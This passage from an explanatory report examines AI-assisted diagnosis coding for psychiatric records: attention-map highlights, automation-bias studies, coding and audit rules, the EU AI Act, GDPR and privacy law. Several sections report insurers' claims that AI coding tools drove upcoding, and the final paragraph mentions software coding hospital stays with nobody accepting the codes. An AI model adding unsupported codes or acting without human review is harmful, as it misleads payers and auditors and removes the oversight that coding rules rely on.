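Highlights may save time partly because coders skip the rest of the note. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 reports drafted by AI. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work, but the review took as long as before because they were responsible for the content and checked all of it. With *MKE-Coder*, by contrast, when the evidence fully supports a code, coders are meant to trust it and skip the rest of the record. The intermediate coders judged almost half of the evidence to be fully supporting.

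Highlights could mislead a coder. Suppose a psychiatric discharge summary opens with "GP referral: ?depression, poor sleep" and ends, 900 words later, with "No depressive disorder. Diagnosis: adjustment disorder." The program proposes F32.9, an unspecified depressive episode, and the attention map highlights "depression" in the first line.

The highlighted word narrows the coder's reading to the opening line, and a coder who stops there misses the diagnosis. It also makes the wrong code look supported, because the word does appear in the note. The map doesn't show that the last line contradicts the code. That line may have no highlights, or "depressive disorder" may be highlighted there and look like more support.

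Defenders of highlights can reply that people reading without help also miss things. Gao and colleagues cite a national survey that put the accuracy of diagnosis coding in Chinese hospitals at about 67%. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI-written medical notes, cites a software vendor's preprint in which clinicians without help found errors in 6.2% of notes and the vendor's automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. The reviewer may have raised false alarms, and the vendor has an interest in the result. Still, the fair comparison for a coder with highlights is a tired coder without them, who may also not finish reading a long note.

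### Do explanations expose a wrong model?

A second reply is that coders will distrust a code if the program highlights something irrelevant. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They showed 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked about pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians saw AI predictions, some of them from models deliberately biased to rely on irrelevant features such as the patient's age or weight. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps on the chest X-rays.

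| AI help | Change in accuracy from 73.0% unaided |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no heatmap | +2.9 points |
| Standard model, with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The harm from the biased models was much larger than the benefit from the standard model. The heatmaps recovered only about two points of the loss, and that gain could be due to chance.

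Highlighted text may help coders spot absurd errors better than the X-ray heatmaps helped these clinicians. A bright area on an X-ray is hard to interpret, but anyone can see that "lives with sister" is poor evidence for depression. Highlights would help less when a psychiatric model relies on drug names, because "sertraline" looks relevant to depression.

Other imaging research finds that an AI's prediction helps clinicians more than a map of the areas that influenced it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and the map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

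In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients with major depression. Some descriptions came with a recommended antidepressant treatment and one of several kinds of explanation. The recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' treatment choices, as judged against a consensus of experts. When a wrong recommendation came with a brief, easily understood explanation, clinicians made worse choices than they did on their own.

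Highlights are also brief and easily understood, so this result is a warning for coding. But a coder can often check a code against the diagnosis in the note, whereas a patient description does not state the right treatment. The result may transfer better to English community services, where the clinician who makes the diagnosis also enters the code, though that clinician at least knows the patient.

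Some studies with positive results could not have detected automation bias. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases where the AI's advice was correct. A participant who always agreed with the AI would have scored perfectly, so the improvement does not show whether the explanations were informative or merely persuasive. The paper recommends testing incorrect advice next.

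*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, which used simulated patients, concludes that successful deployment depends more on the model's clinical performance and on users' initial attitudes and biases than on the explanation interface.

### Displays that make the reader look further

A display could show evidence against a code as well as for it, in two colours or as two lists of quotations. None of the coding trials above tested this. MKE-Coder comes closest, sorting evidence into full, partial and no support. Nearly half of the evidence supported only some aspects of a code, so the coder knows what to look for in the record.

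Counterfactual explanations show how the input would have to change for the model to change its answer. For the anxious patient who lost his job, the display might show that the model would not assign the adjustment disorder code without the phrase "since he lost his job in March". In an experiment described in the imaging review, 118 people gave counterfactual explanations higher ratings for understanding, trust and satisfaction than two methods that mark influential areas. The participants were not medical experts, and higher trust is not evidence of better decisions.

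Another approach is to have the reader decide before seeing the suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other designs with 199 people who made decisions about the nutritional content of meals. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than ordinary explanations did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, which is a reason not to choose a coding display by satisfaction scores.

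Coders who choose a code before seeing the program's output lose some of the time that the software saves. The loss is small for a 300-word psychiatric history, which takes a minute or two to read, but an inpatient record can run to many thousands of words. A hospital could instead have coders work without help on a sample of records and compare their codes with the program's.

Chen, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, simulated human review of a share of MIMIC-IV records. Without review, PLM-ICD's micro-F1 on these general hospital summaries was 0.593. It rose to 0.742 when reviewers checked the fifth of admissions with the most money at risk and corrected every error, and to 0.698 when they missed 30% of the errors. Choosing the admissions the model was least certain about worked no better than choosing at random.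 A random sample would therefore be a sensible start in psychiatry, especially where codes do not determine payment.

The simulation assumes that reviewers miss errors at the same rate everywhere and never introduce new ones. Gao's interns did introduce new errors. Automation bias would make the miss rate uneven, because reviewers would miss more errors where the evidence looked most convincing.

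Two studies of other medical decisions used methods that would help make a better test of highlights. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, 22 physicians read 16 written cases, half of them with an AI list of ten possible diagnoses. The list included the right diagnosis for eight of the 16 cases and omitted it for the other eight, so the researchers could examine the effect of bad advice separately. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians chose insulin doses first alone, then with the AI's dose, and then with an explanation added. For ten cases, the researchers shuffled the explanation to make it wrong without telling the clinicians.

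A psychiatric hospital could combine the two designs. It could give coders notes with a known mix of right and wrong F codes, showing some codes without highlights, some with their own highlights, and some with highlights taken from a different code. If coders accepted codes as readily with the swapped highlights as with the codes' own, they would be responding to the presence of shading and ignoring the words.

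## What audits and the law require, and what an attention map can supply

Months or years after a code is assigned, an insurer, a government agency or the hospital's own auditor may check the record for the passage that supports it. They apply the same test whether a person or a program chose the code, and they do not consider the model's reasons for proposing it.

### What counts as support for a code

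The CDC's *ICD-10-CM October 1 2026 FY27 Guidelines* (2026) have set the American coding rules since October 2026. A code depends on what the provider, the clinician responsible for the diagnosis, has stated: "The provider's statement that the patient has a particular condition is sufficient." The coder does not weigh the clinical criteria behind the statement, but must ask the provider if the record contradicts itself.

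A psychiatric note can therefore describe a depressive episode in detail and still not support a code for one. The table applies the American rules to phrases from an invented outpatient note. The PHQ-9 is a nine-question depression questionnaire.

| Highlighted words | Written by | Do they support a depression code? |
|---|---|---|
| "low mood for six weeks" | Psychiatrist | No. This is a symptom, which has its own code if the provider has not established a diagnosis |
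| "continue sertraline" | Psychiatrist | No. A prescription is not a diagnostic statement |
| "PHQ-9 score 12" | Nurse | No. The diagnosis has to come from the provider |
| "probable major depressive disorder" | Psychiatrist | Not in a clinic, but yes at discharge from a psychiatric hospital |
| "depression" | Psychiatrist | Yes, but only the American code for unspecified depression, F32.A |
| "major depressive disorder, single episode, moderate" | Psychiatrist | Yes, F32.1 |

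An attention map for depression could highlight any of these phrases, and each may have raised the model's probability. "Sertraline" is a likely candidate because models readily learn drug-name shortcuts. A map that highlights "low mood" and "sertraline" may therefore describe the model faithfully and still leave the coder without valid support for the code. The fourth row is difficult for any text-only method because the answer depends on where the clinician saw the patient.

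Who wrote an entry also matters, because the CDC guidelines let coders take only a few items, such as the blood alcohol level, from clinicians other than the provider. The associated diagnosis, such as an alcohol-related disorder in category F10, must still come from the provider. An attention map over a ward record would not show whether a nurse or a psychiatrist wrote a highlighted sentence.

The English rules lead to a similar result. NHS England's *National Clinical Coding Standards ICD-10 5th Edition for Morbidity Coding* (2024) describes the medical record as "the source of truth for the purposes of clinical coding". When the record is insufficient, the coder must ask the responsible consultant or a designated representative. Coders are also not responsible for searching earlier hospital stays for conditions to code, because old information may be inaccurate or irrelevant to the current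 stay. So if a program highlights a manic episode from a 2019 admission, the coder has good reason to ask the consultant about it, but not yet to assign F31. NHS England has amended the standards since that edition, and its *NHS Classifications Browser* carries the current text.

English auditors check coded data against these standards to see whether each code is right, whether the codes together give a complete picture of the episode, and whether they are in the right order, with the main condition first. A label-wise map is relevant only to the first check. It cannot show that a code is missing or that the codes are in the wrong order.

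### Correctly coded and still disputed

American insurers also run clinical validation audits, which Frias (2026) contrasts with ordinary coding audits in *Clinical Validation Audits Are Putting Hospital Reimbursement at Risk*. In a coding audit, the provider's statement is generally enough, but in a clinical validation audit the insurer looks for objective evidence of the condition, such as laboratory results, imaging, clinical signs and response to treatment. A hospital can code sepsis correctly and still lose part of the payment because the insurer judges the evidence too weak. Frias is an executive at EnableComp, which sells billing services to hospitals, so the article's complaint about insurers is partisan, but the distinction between the two audits does not depend on that complaint.

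Psychiatry has few laboratory results, so an insurer who doubted a diagnosis of major depression would look for symptoms, their duration and their effect on the patient's life. "Low mood for six weeks" is of little use in the first kind of audit and good evidence in the second. Highlights could help a hospital find such passages for an appeal. A checked quotation for each diagnostic criterion would be more useful, because it would also show which criteria the note leaves unsupported.

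### Audits of Medicare Advantage plans

The most systematic American audits concern Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run plans for people covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for those over 65. The government pays a plan more for members with certain recorded diagnoses. Under the payment formula that took full effect in 2026, moderate or severe major depression can raise the payment but mild or unspecified depression does not, so a single word about severity in a psychiatric note can change how much the plan receives.

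CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, checks these diagnoses through Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV) audits. *Update on the Status of Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audits* (Ferraina, 2026), a memo to the plans, describes the procedure. CMS samples 35 to 200 members from a plan's contract. For each audited condition, the plan may submit up to two medical records, and one valid record is enough to justify the payment. CMS plans to give its coders an AI support tool, but certified human coders will make every decision that could lead to a finding of overpayment.

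A valid record must come from the right year and from an acceptable kind of visit and clinician, and it must have the clinician's signature and credentials. An attention map shows none of this. Highlighting could still help earlier, when the plan has to pick two records out of several years of notes, but a search for diagnostic statements would probably work at least as well.

The amount a plan must repay depends on whether CMS may extrapolate from a sample to the whole contract. Suppose an audit of 200 members finds $40,000 in unsupported payments, or $200 per member. The plan would repay $40,000 without extrapolation, but $10 million if CMS applied the rate to all 50,000 members. WilmerHale's *Decision Vacating CMS Rule Governing RADV Audits Has Important Implications* (2025) reports that a federal court in Texas threw out the rule on extrapolation on September 25, 2025, because CMS had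 violated procedural requirements. The government appealed in November 2025. Mondaq's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* reports that, as of March 2026, CMS had not decided whether to extrapolate in its audits for payment year 2020.

Evidence for those audits also has to last for years. Payments for 2020 rest mainly on diagnoses from 2019, and the plans had until August 28, 2026 to submit the records. A hospital that replaces its coding model every year would be explaining a code assigned by a model it no longer runs.

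Submitting unsupported codes can also lead to court. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly submits a false claim to the government can owe three times the damage plus penalties, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth. A Florida medical group agreed to pay $542 million after the Justice Department accused it of manufacturing diagnosis codes for Medicare Advantage patients from 2020 to 2024 (Parduhn, 2026, *Humana-owned Villages Health agrees to $542M settlement for overbilling Medicare*). Federal auditors also found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years at two plans (Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*). Upcoding means reporting more severe or more numerous conditions than the patient's record justifies.

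In such a case, a stored evidence trail can help either side. It can show that a coder found the diagnosis and pointed to it, or that a coder accepted 400 suggestions in an hour, each with "sertraline" as the only highlighted word. A prosecutor might well describe the second coder's conduct as reckless.

### The dispute over AI-assisted coding

American insurers had alleged for years that hospitals' AI billing tools raise costs, and in 2026 they published the first research to quantify the effect, according to HFMA's *Fast Finance*, a news service for hospital finance staff. Hospitals have responded with their own figures, but neither side's figures cover psychiatric codes or how software displays evidence.

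Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analysed inpatient claims from April 2022 to March 2025 in the insurers' first study, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*. They work for Blue Health Intelligence, the data analytics partner of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers that gains if hospitals charge less. The share of admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the rest. American insurers usually pay a fixed sum for each type of hospital stay, and a secondary diagnosis can move the stay into a better-paid tier.

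Their main example is anaemia after childbirth. The table compares hospitals where the diagnosis became much more common with the others.

| Share of maternity admissions | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia coded, fast-growing hospitals | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Blood transfusion, fast-growing hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Anaemia coded, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Blood transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

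Wennberg and colleagues interpret this as more coding without more care, but part of the rise might be overdue correction of missing codes. The fast-growing hospitals started at about half the rate of the others, and nearly half of their 8.3-point rise only brought them level. The rest of the rise is harder to explain that way. Transfusion is also a crude check, since doctors treat milder anaemia with iron.

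One insurer then audited maternity charts at a hospital system with extreme growth and found that fewer than 20% of the cases met clinical criteria for the diagnosis. This is the strongest evidence in the study, but it comes from one system, and the insurer chose the criteria and the reviewing doctor. It was also a clinical validation audit, so the hospital's coders may have followed the coding rules exactly if physicians had written the diagnosis in the chart.

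The study did not measure AI use. It infers a link because hospitals were adopting AI documentation and coding tools in the same years. It estimates that coding accounted for about a fifth (just under two percentage points) of a 9% rise in inpatient costs per member, but it does not estimate the effect of the software. HFMA puts the three-year total from this research at $2.3 billion, including $1.67 billion for outpatients.

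The association's second study followed in September. Niasse (2026), in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, reports the study's estimate of $942 million in added inpatient costs over 2024 and 2025 compared with 2023, including $653 million from secondary conditions. After major bowel surgery, for instance, codes for partial blockage of the intestine rose by 55%. Muoio (2026), in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, quotes the association's Razia Hashmi as conceding that "there may be an element of correct coding there", though Hashmi thought technology-assisted upcoding more likely.

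Hospitals reject the accusation. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes the trend to older and sicker patients, the move of simpler cases to outpatient care and changes in the coding rules. Its evidence comes from the hospitals' side too, including an analysis with Vizient that found the case-mix index, which reflects the severity of hospitals' cases, rose roughly 5% in the five years to 2024. The association also accuses insurers of upcoding their own Medicare Advantage members, citing a settlement by Aetna in March 2026 and a Massachusetts lawsuit against UnitedHealthcare in May. LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026) reports that companies selling coding tools argue the software corrects years of under-documentation.

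Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) reports that Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the extra diagnoses are real ones that hospitals used to miss. He said that others raise the payment but make no difference to the patient's care.

The insurers' association suspects that software derives many secondary diagnoses from single laboratory values. If hospitals stored the supporting passage with every code, an auditor could count how many codes rest on a physician's statement and how many on a laboratory value. In psychiatry, the auditor could check whether a depression code rests on the psychiatrist's diagnosis or on a PHQ-9 score. An attention map would be poorly suited to this because it might highlight the score even when the diagnosis is two lines below.

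Psychiatric hospitals are probably less exposed to this particular dispute. Medicare pays them by the day, with smaller adjustments for diagnosis.

### Is coding software high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Coding software could fall into that class in two ways.

One way an AI system can be high-risk is through product law, if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a check by an outside body before sale. Software that only assigns codes for billing and statistics is generally not a medical device, but software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually is, and usually needs the outside check. A coding tool can easily become a medical device. Tran and Kavuluru suggested that their model might catch missed diagnoses, and a vendor who advertised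 that use to clinicians would be describing a medical device.

The other route is a list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, including systems that public authorities use to decide eligibility for healthcare services or benefits, systems that set prices for health and life insurance, and systems that triage emergency patients. Translating a finished record into codes is none of these. An insurer's program that read psychiatric notes, assigned F codes and priced a policy from them would be on the list. The Act exempts listed systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate personal characteristics such as health.

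Ordinary coding software therefore seems to fall outside the high-risk class, though no court has ruled on the point. If a system is inside it, these duties matter most for evidence:

- The system must automatically log events over its lifetime, and both the provider and the organisation using it must keep the logs for at least six months.
- The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. The Act names automation bias as something they must be aware of.
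- Someone significantly affected by a decision based on a system in Annex III can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

None of these duties requires an attention map. A map might help with the second, but the trials of heatmaps and explanations give little reason to think shading alone protects people from automation bias. Six months is also much shorter than the seven years between a diagnosis and its audit in the American example.

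As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act applied the high-risk rules to Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 and to regulated products from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. A hospital should take its dates from the consolidated text of the Act, because the 2024 timetable is no longer safe to plan by. The Act generally does not apply to English hospitals, which are outside the EU.

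### Explaining an automated decision

European data protection law applies more widely, regardless of the software's risk class. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people subject to certain fully automated decisions ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase on February 27, 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check.

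The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to the personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every computing step is enough. The Court suggested that telling the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result could be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

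Attention maps fit this standard badly. A map displays one intermediate step of a calculation, and the customer was entitled to more than that. The explanation must also concern the procedure actually applied, so a merely plausible highlight would not meet the standard either. A deletion test comes much closer, because it gives a result that a patient could understand in one sentence. In the four-chunk note, the program would still assign the depression code if only one of "low mood" and "sertraline" were missing, but not if both were.

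Most coding would not trigger the right, which applies only to decisions made without real human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects. An F code in a statistical return has no such effects. The case would be different if an insurer refused cover because of an F code that nobody had checked. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, about another credit-rating company, the Court had already held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision when a third party draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, whoever produced the code might owe the explanation, as well as the insurer. The GDPR also restricts automated decisions based on health data more tightly, allowing them mainly with explicit consent or for substantial public interest.

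The Dun & Bradstreet ruling does not bind English courts, though they may take it into account. The UK rewrote its version of these rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but people can still obtain information about significant automated decisions, contest them and ask for a human to intervene.

### American rules on decision support

The closest American equivalent is HTI-1, a federal rule issued in late 2023 that covers developers of certified electronic health record systems. From January 2025, it required them to give users facts about each predictive tool they supply, including its intended use, its training data, how the developer tested its validity and fairness, and how the developer maintains it. The rule defines a predictive tool broadly enough to include a program that classifies notes, if the record vendor supplies it.

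These facts describe the model as a whole, so a vendor could comply fully without explaining any individual code. A psychiatric hospital could still learn something from them that a map cannot show, for example that the developer trained the model only on intensive care summaries. In December 2025 the same federal office proposed to drop these model descriptions from the certification requirements, as part of a wider deregulation called HTI-5. A hospital that wants them should therefore ask for them in its contract.

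Another 2024 federal rule, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, requires hospitals to look for discrimination in tools that support decisions about patient care. In explaining the rule, the health department listed automated medical coding among the uses this requirement does not cover. Coding software that underdiagnoses anxiety in girls would therefore fall outside the requirement, even though the missing codes may later affect research and funding.

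### Sensitive passages

A coding map shows psychiatric text to people who are not treating the patient, and some of that text has special protection. American privacy law (HIPAA) defines psychotherapy notes as a therapist's notes on the content of counselling conversations, kept separate from the rest of the record. A hospital needs the patient's written authorisation for almost any use of them, including billing. The definition excludes medication, test results and summaries of diagnosis, symptoms and progress, so a coding program can work from those. Session notes lose the special protection if a therapist pastes them into the ordinary record.

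Records from federally assisted programmes that treat substance use are covered by 42 CFR Part 2. A 2024 revision, with a compliance deadline of February 2026, lets a patient give a single consent for all future treatment, payment and administrative uses. Nobody may use the records against the patient in legal proceedings without the patient's consent or a court order. These rules matter for the substance use codes, F10 to F19. If a hospital merges such records with its own, the software has to track where each sentence came from, and attention weights do not contain this information.

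HIPAA also requires hospitals to limit what billing staff see to the minimum they need, and the GDPR has a similar principle. In an invented example, a note for a patient with post-traumatic stress disorder includes "assaulted by her stepfather at the age of nine" and ends with "Diagnosis: PTSD". An attention map for the PTSD code, F43.1, might well shade the assault most darkly, and a faithful map would have to if those words influenced the model most. The coder needs only the last line. Here the coding rules and the privacy rules both favour the clinician's diagnostic statement, which reveals the least about the patient's life.

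Saved maps and quotations copy the sensitive text, often into a log that more people can open than the record itself. The software can instead store the position of the evidence in the note, such as characters 15 to 24, and fetch the words only for someone with permission to read the note.

### One audit record

The invented discharge summary from the previous section opens with "GP referral: ?depression, poor sleep" and ends with "No depressive disorder. Diagnosis: adjustment disorder." The program proposed F32.9 and highlighted "depression" in the first line. This time the coder read to the end, rejected F32.9 and assigned F43.2, the code for adjustment disorders. The table shows, with invented details, what an English trust might store for this case.

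| Field | Entry | Does the attention map fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Note version | Discharge summary, version 2, signed by the consultant on 9 November 2026, with a digital fingerprint of the text | No |
| Text the model read | The whole summary, nothing cut off | No |
| Model version | Version 3.1, threshold 0.5 | No |
| Code proposed | F32.9, probability 0.71 | No |
| Words highlighted | Characters 15–24, display cut-off 0.1 | Yes |
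| Evidence span | Characters 5,601–5,655, written by the consultant | No, although a map can suggest a candidate |
| Rules applied | English coding standards, edition in force on the date of coding | No |
| Final code | F43.2 | No |
| Who accepted it | Coder 114, on 12 November 2026 | No |
| Reason | The consultant ruled out a depressive disorder and diagnosed an adjustment disorder | No |

The digital fingerprint is a short string computed from the text, which changes if anyone edits the note. Without it, a late amendment could shift every character position unnoticed, and the stored span would point to the wrong words. The highlighted words and the evidence span have separate fields because the highlighted words are what the program showed the coder, while the evidence span is what justifies the code. An auditor of the final code needs the evidence span, which in this case has no words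 in common with the highlighted ones.

Storing the highlighted words is still worthwhile for the hospital's own checks. Across thousands of records, the hospital could count how often coders accept the highlighted words as evidence without looking further, and check whether auditors overturn those codes more often. It has to save the highlights and the display cut-off at the time of coding, because a retrained model may not reproduce them.

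A person has to supply the last two entries. A language model could write a fluent reason for F43.2 or F32.9, but the auditor would have to check that too. When software codes a stay without human involvement, as one product for American hospitals now does, the accurate entry under "Who accepted it" is "nobody".
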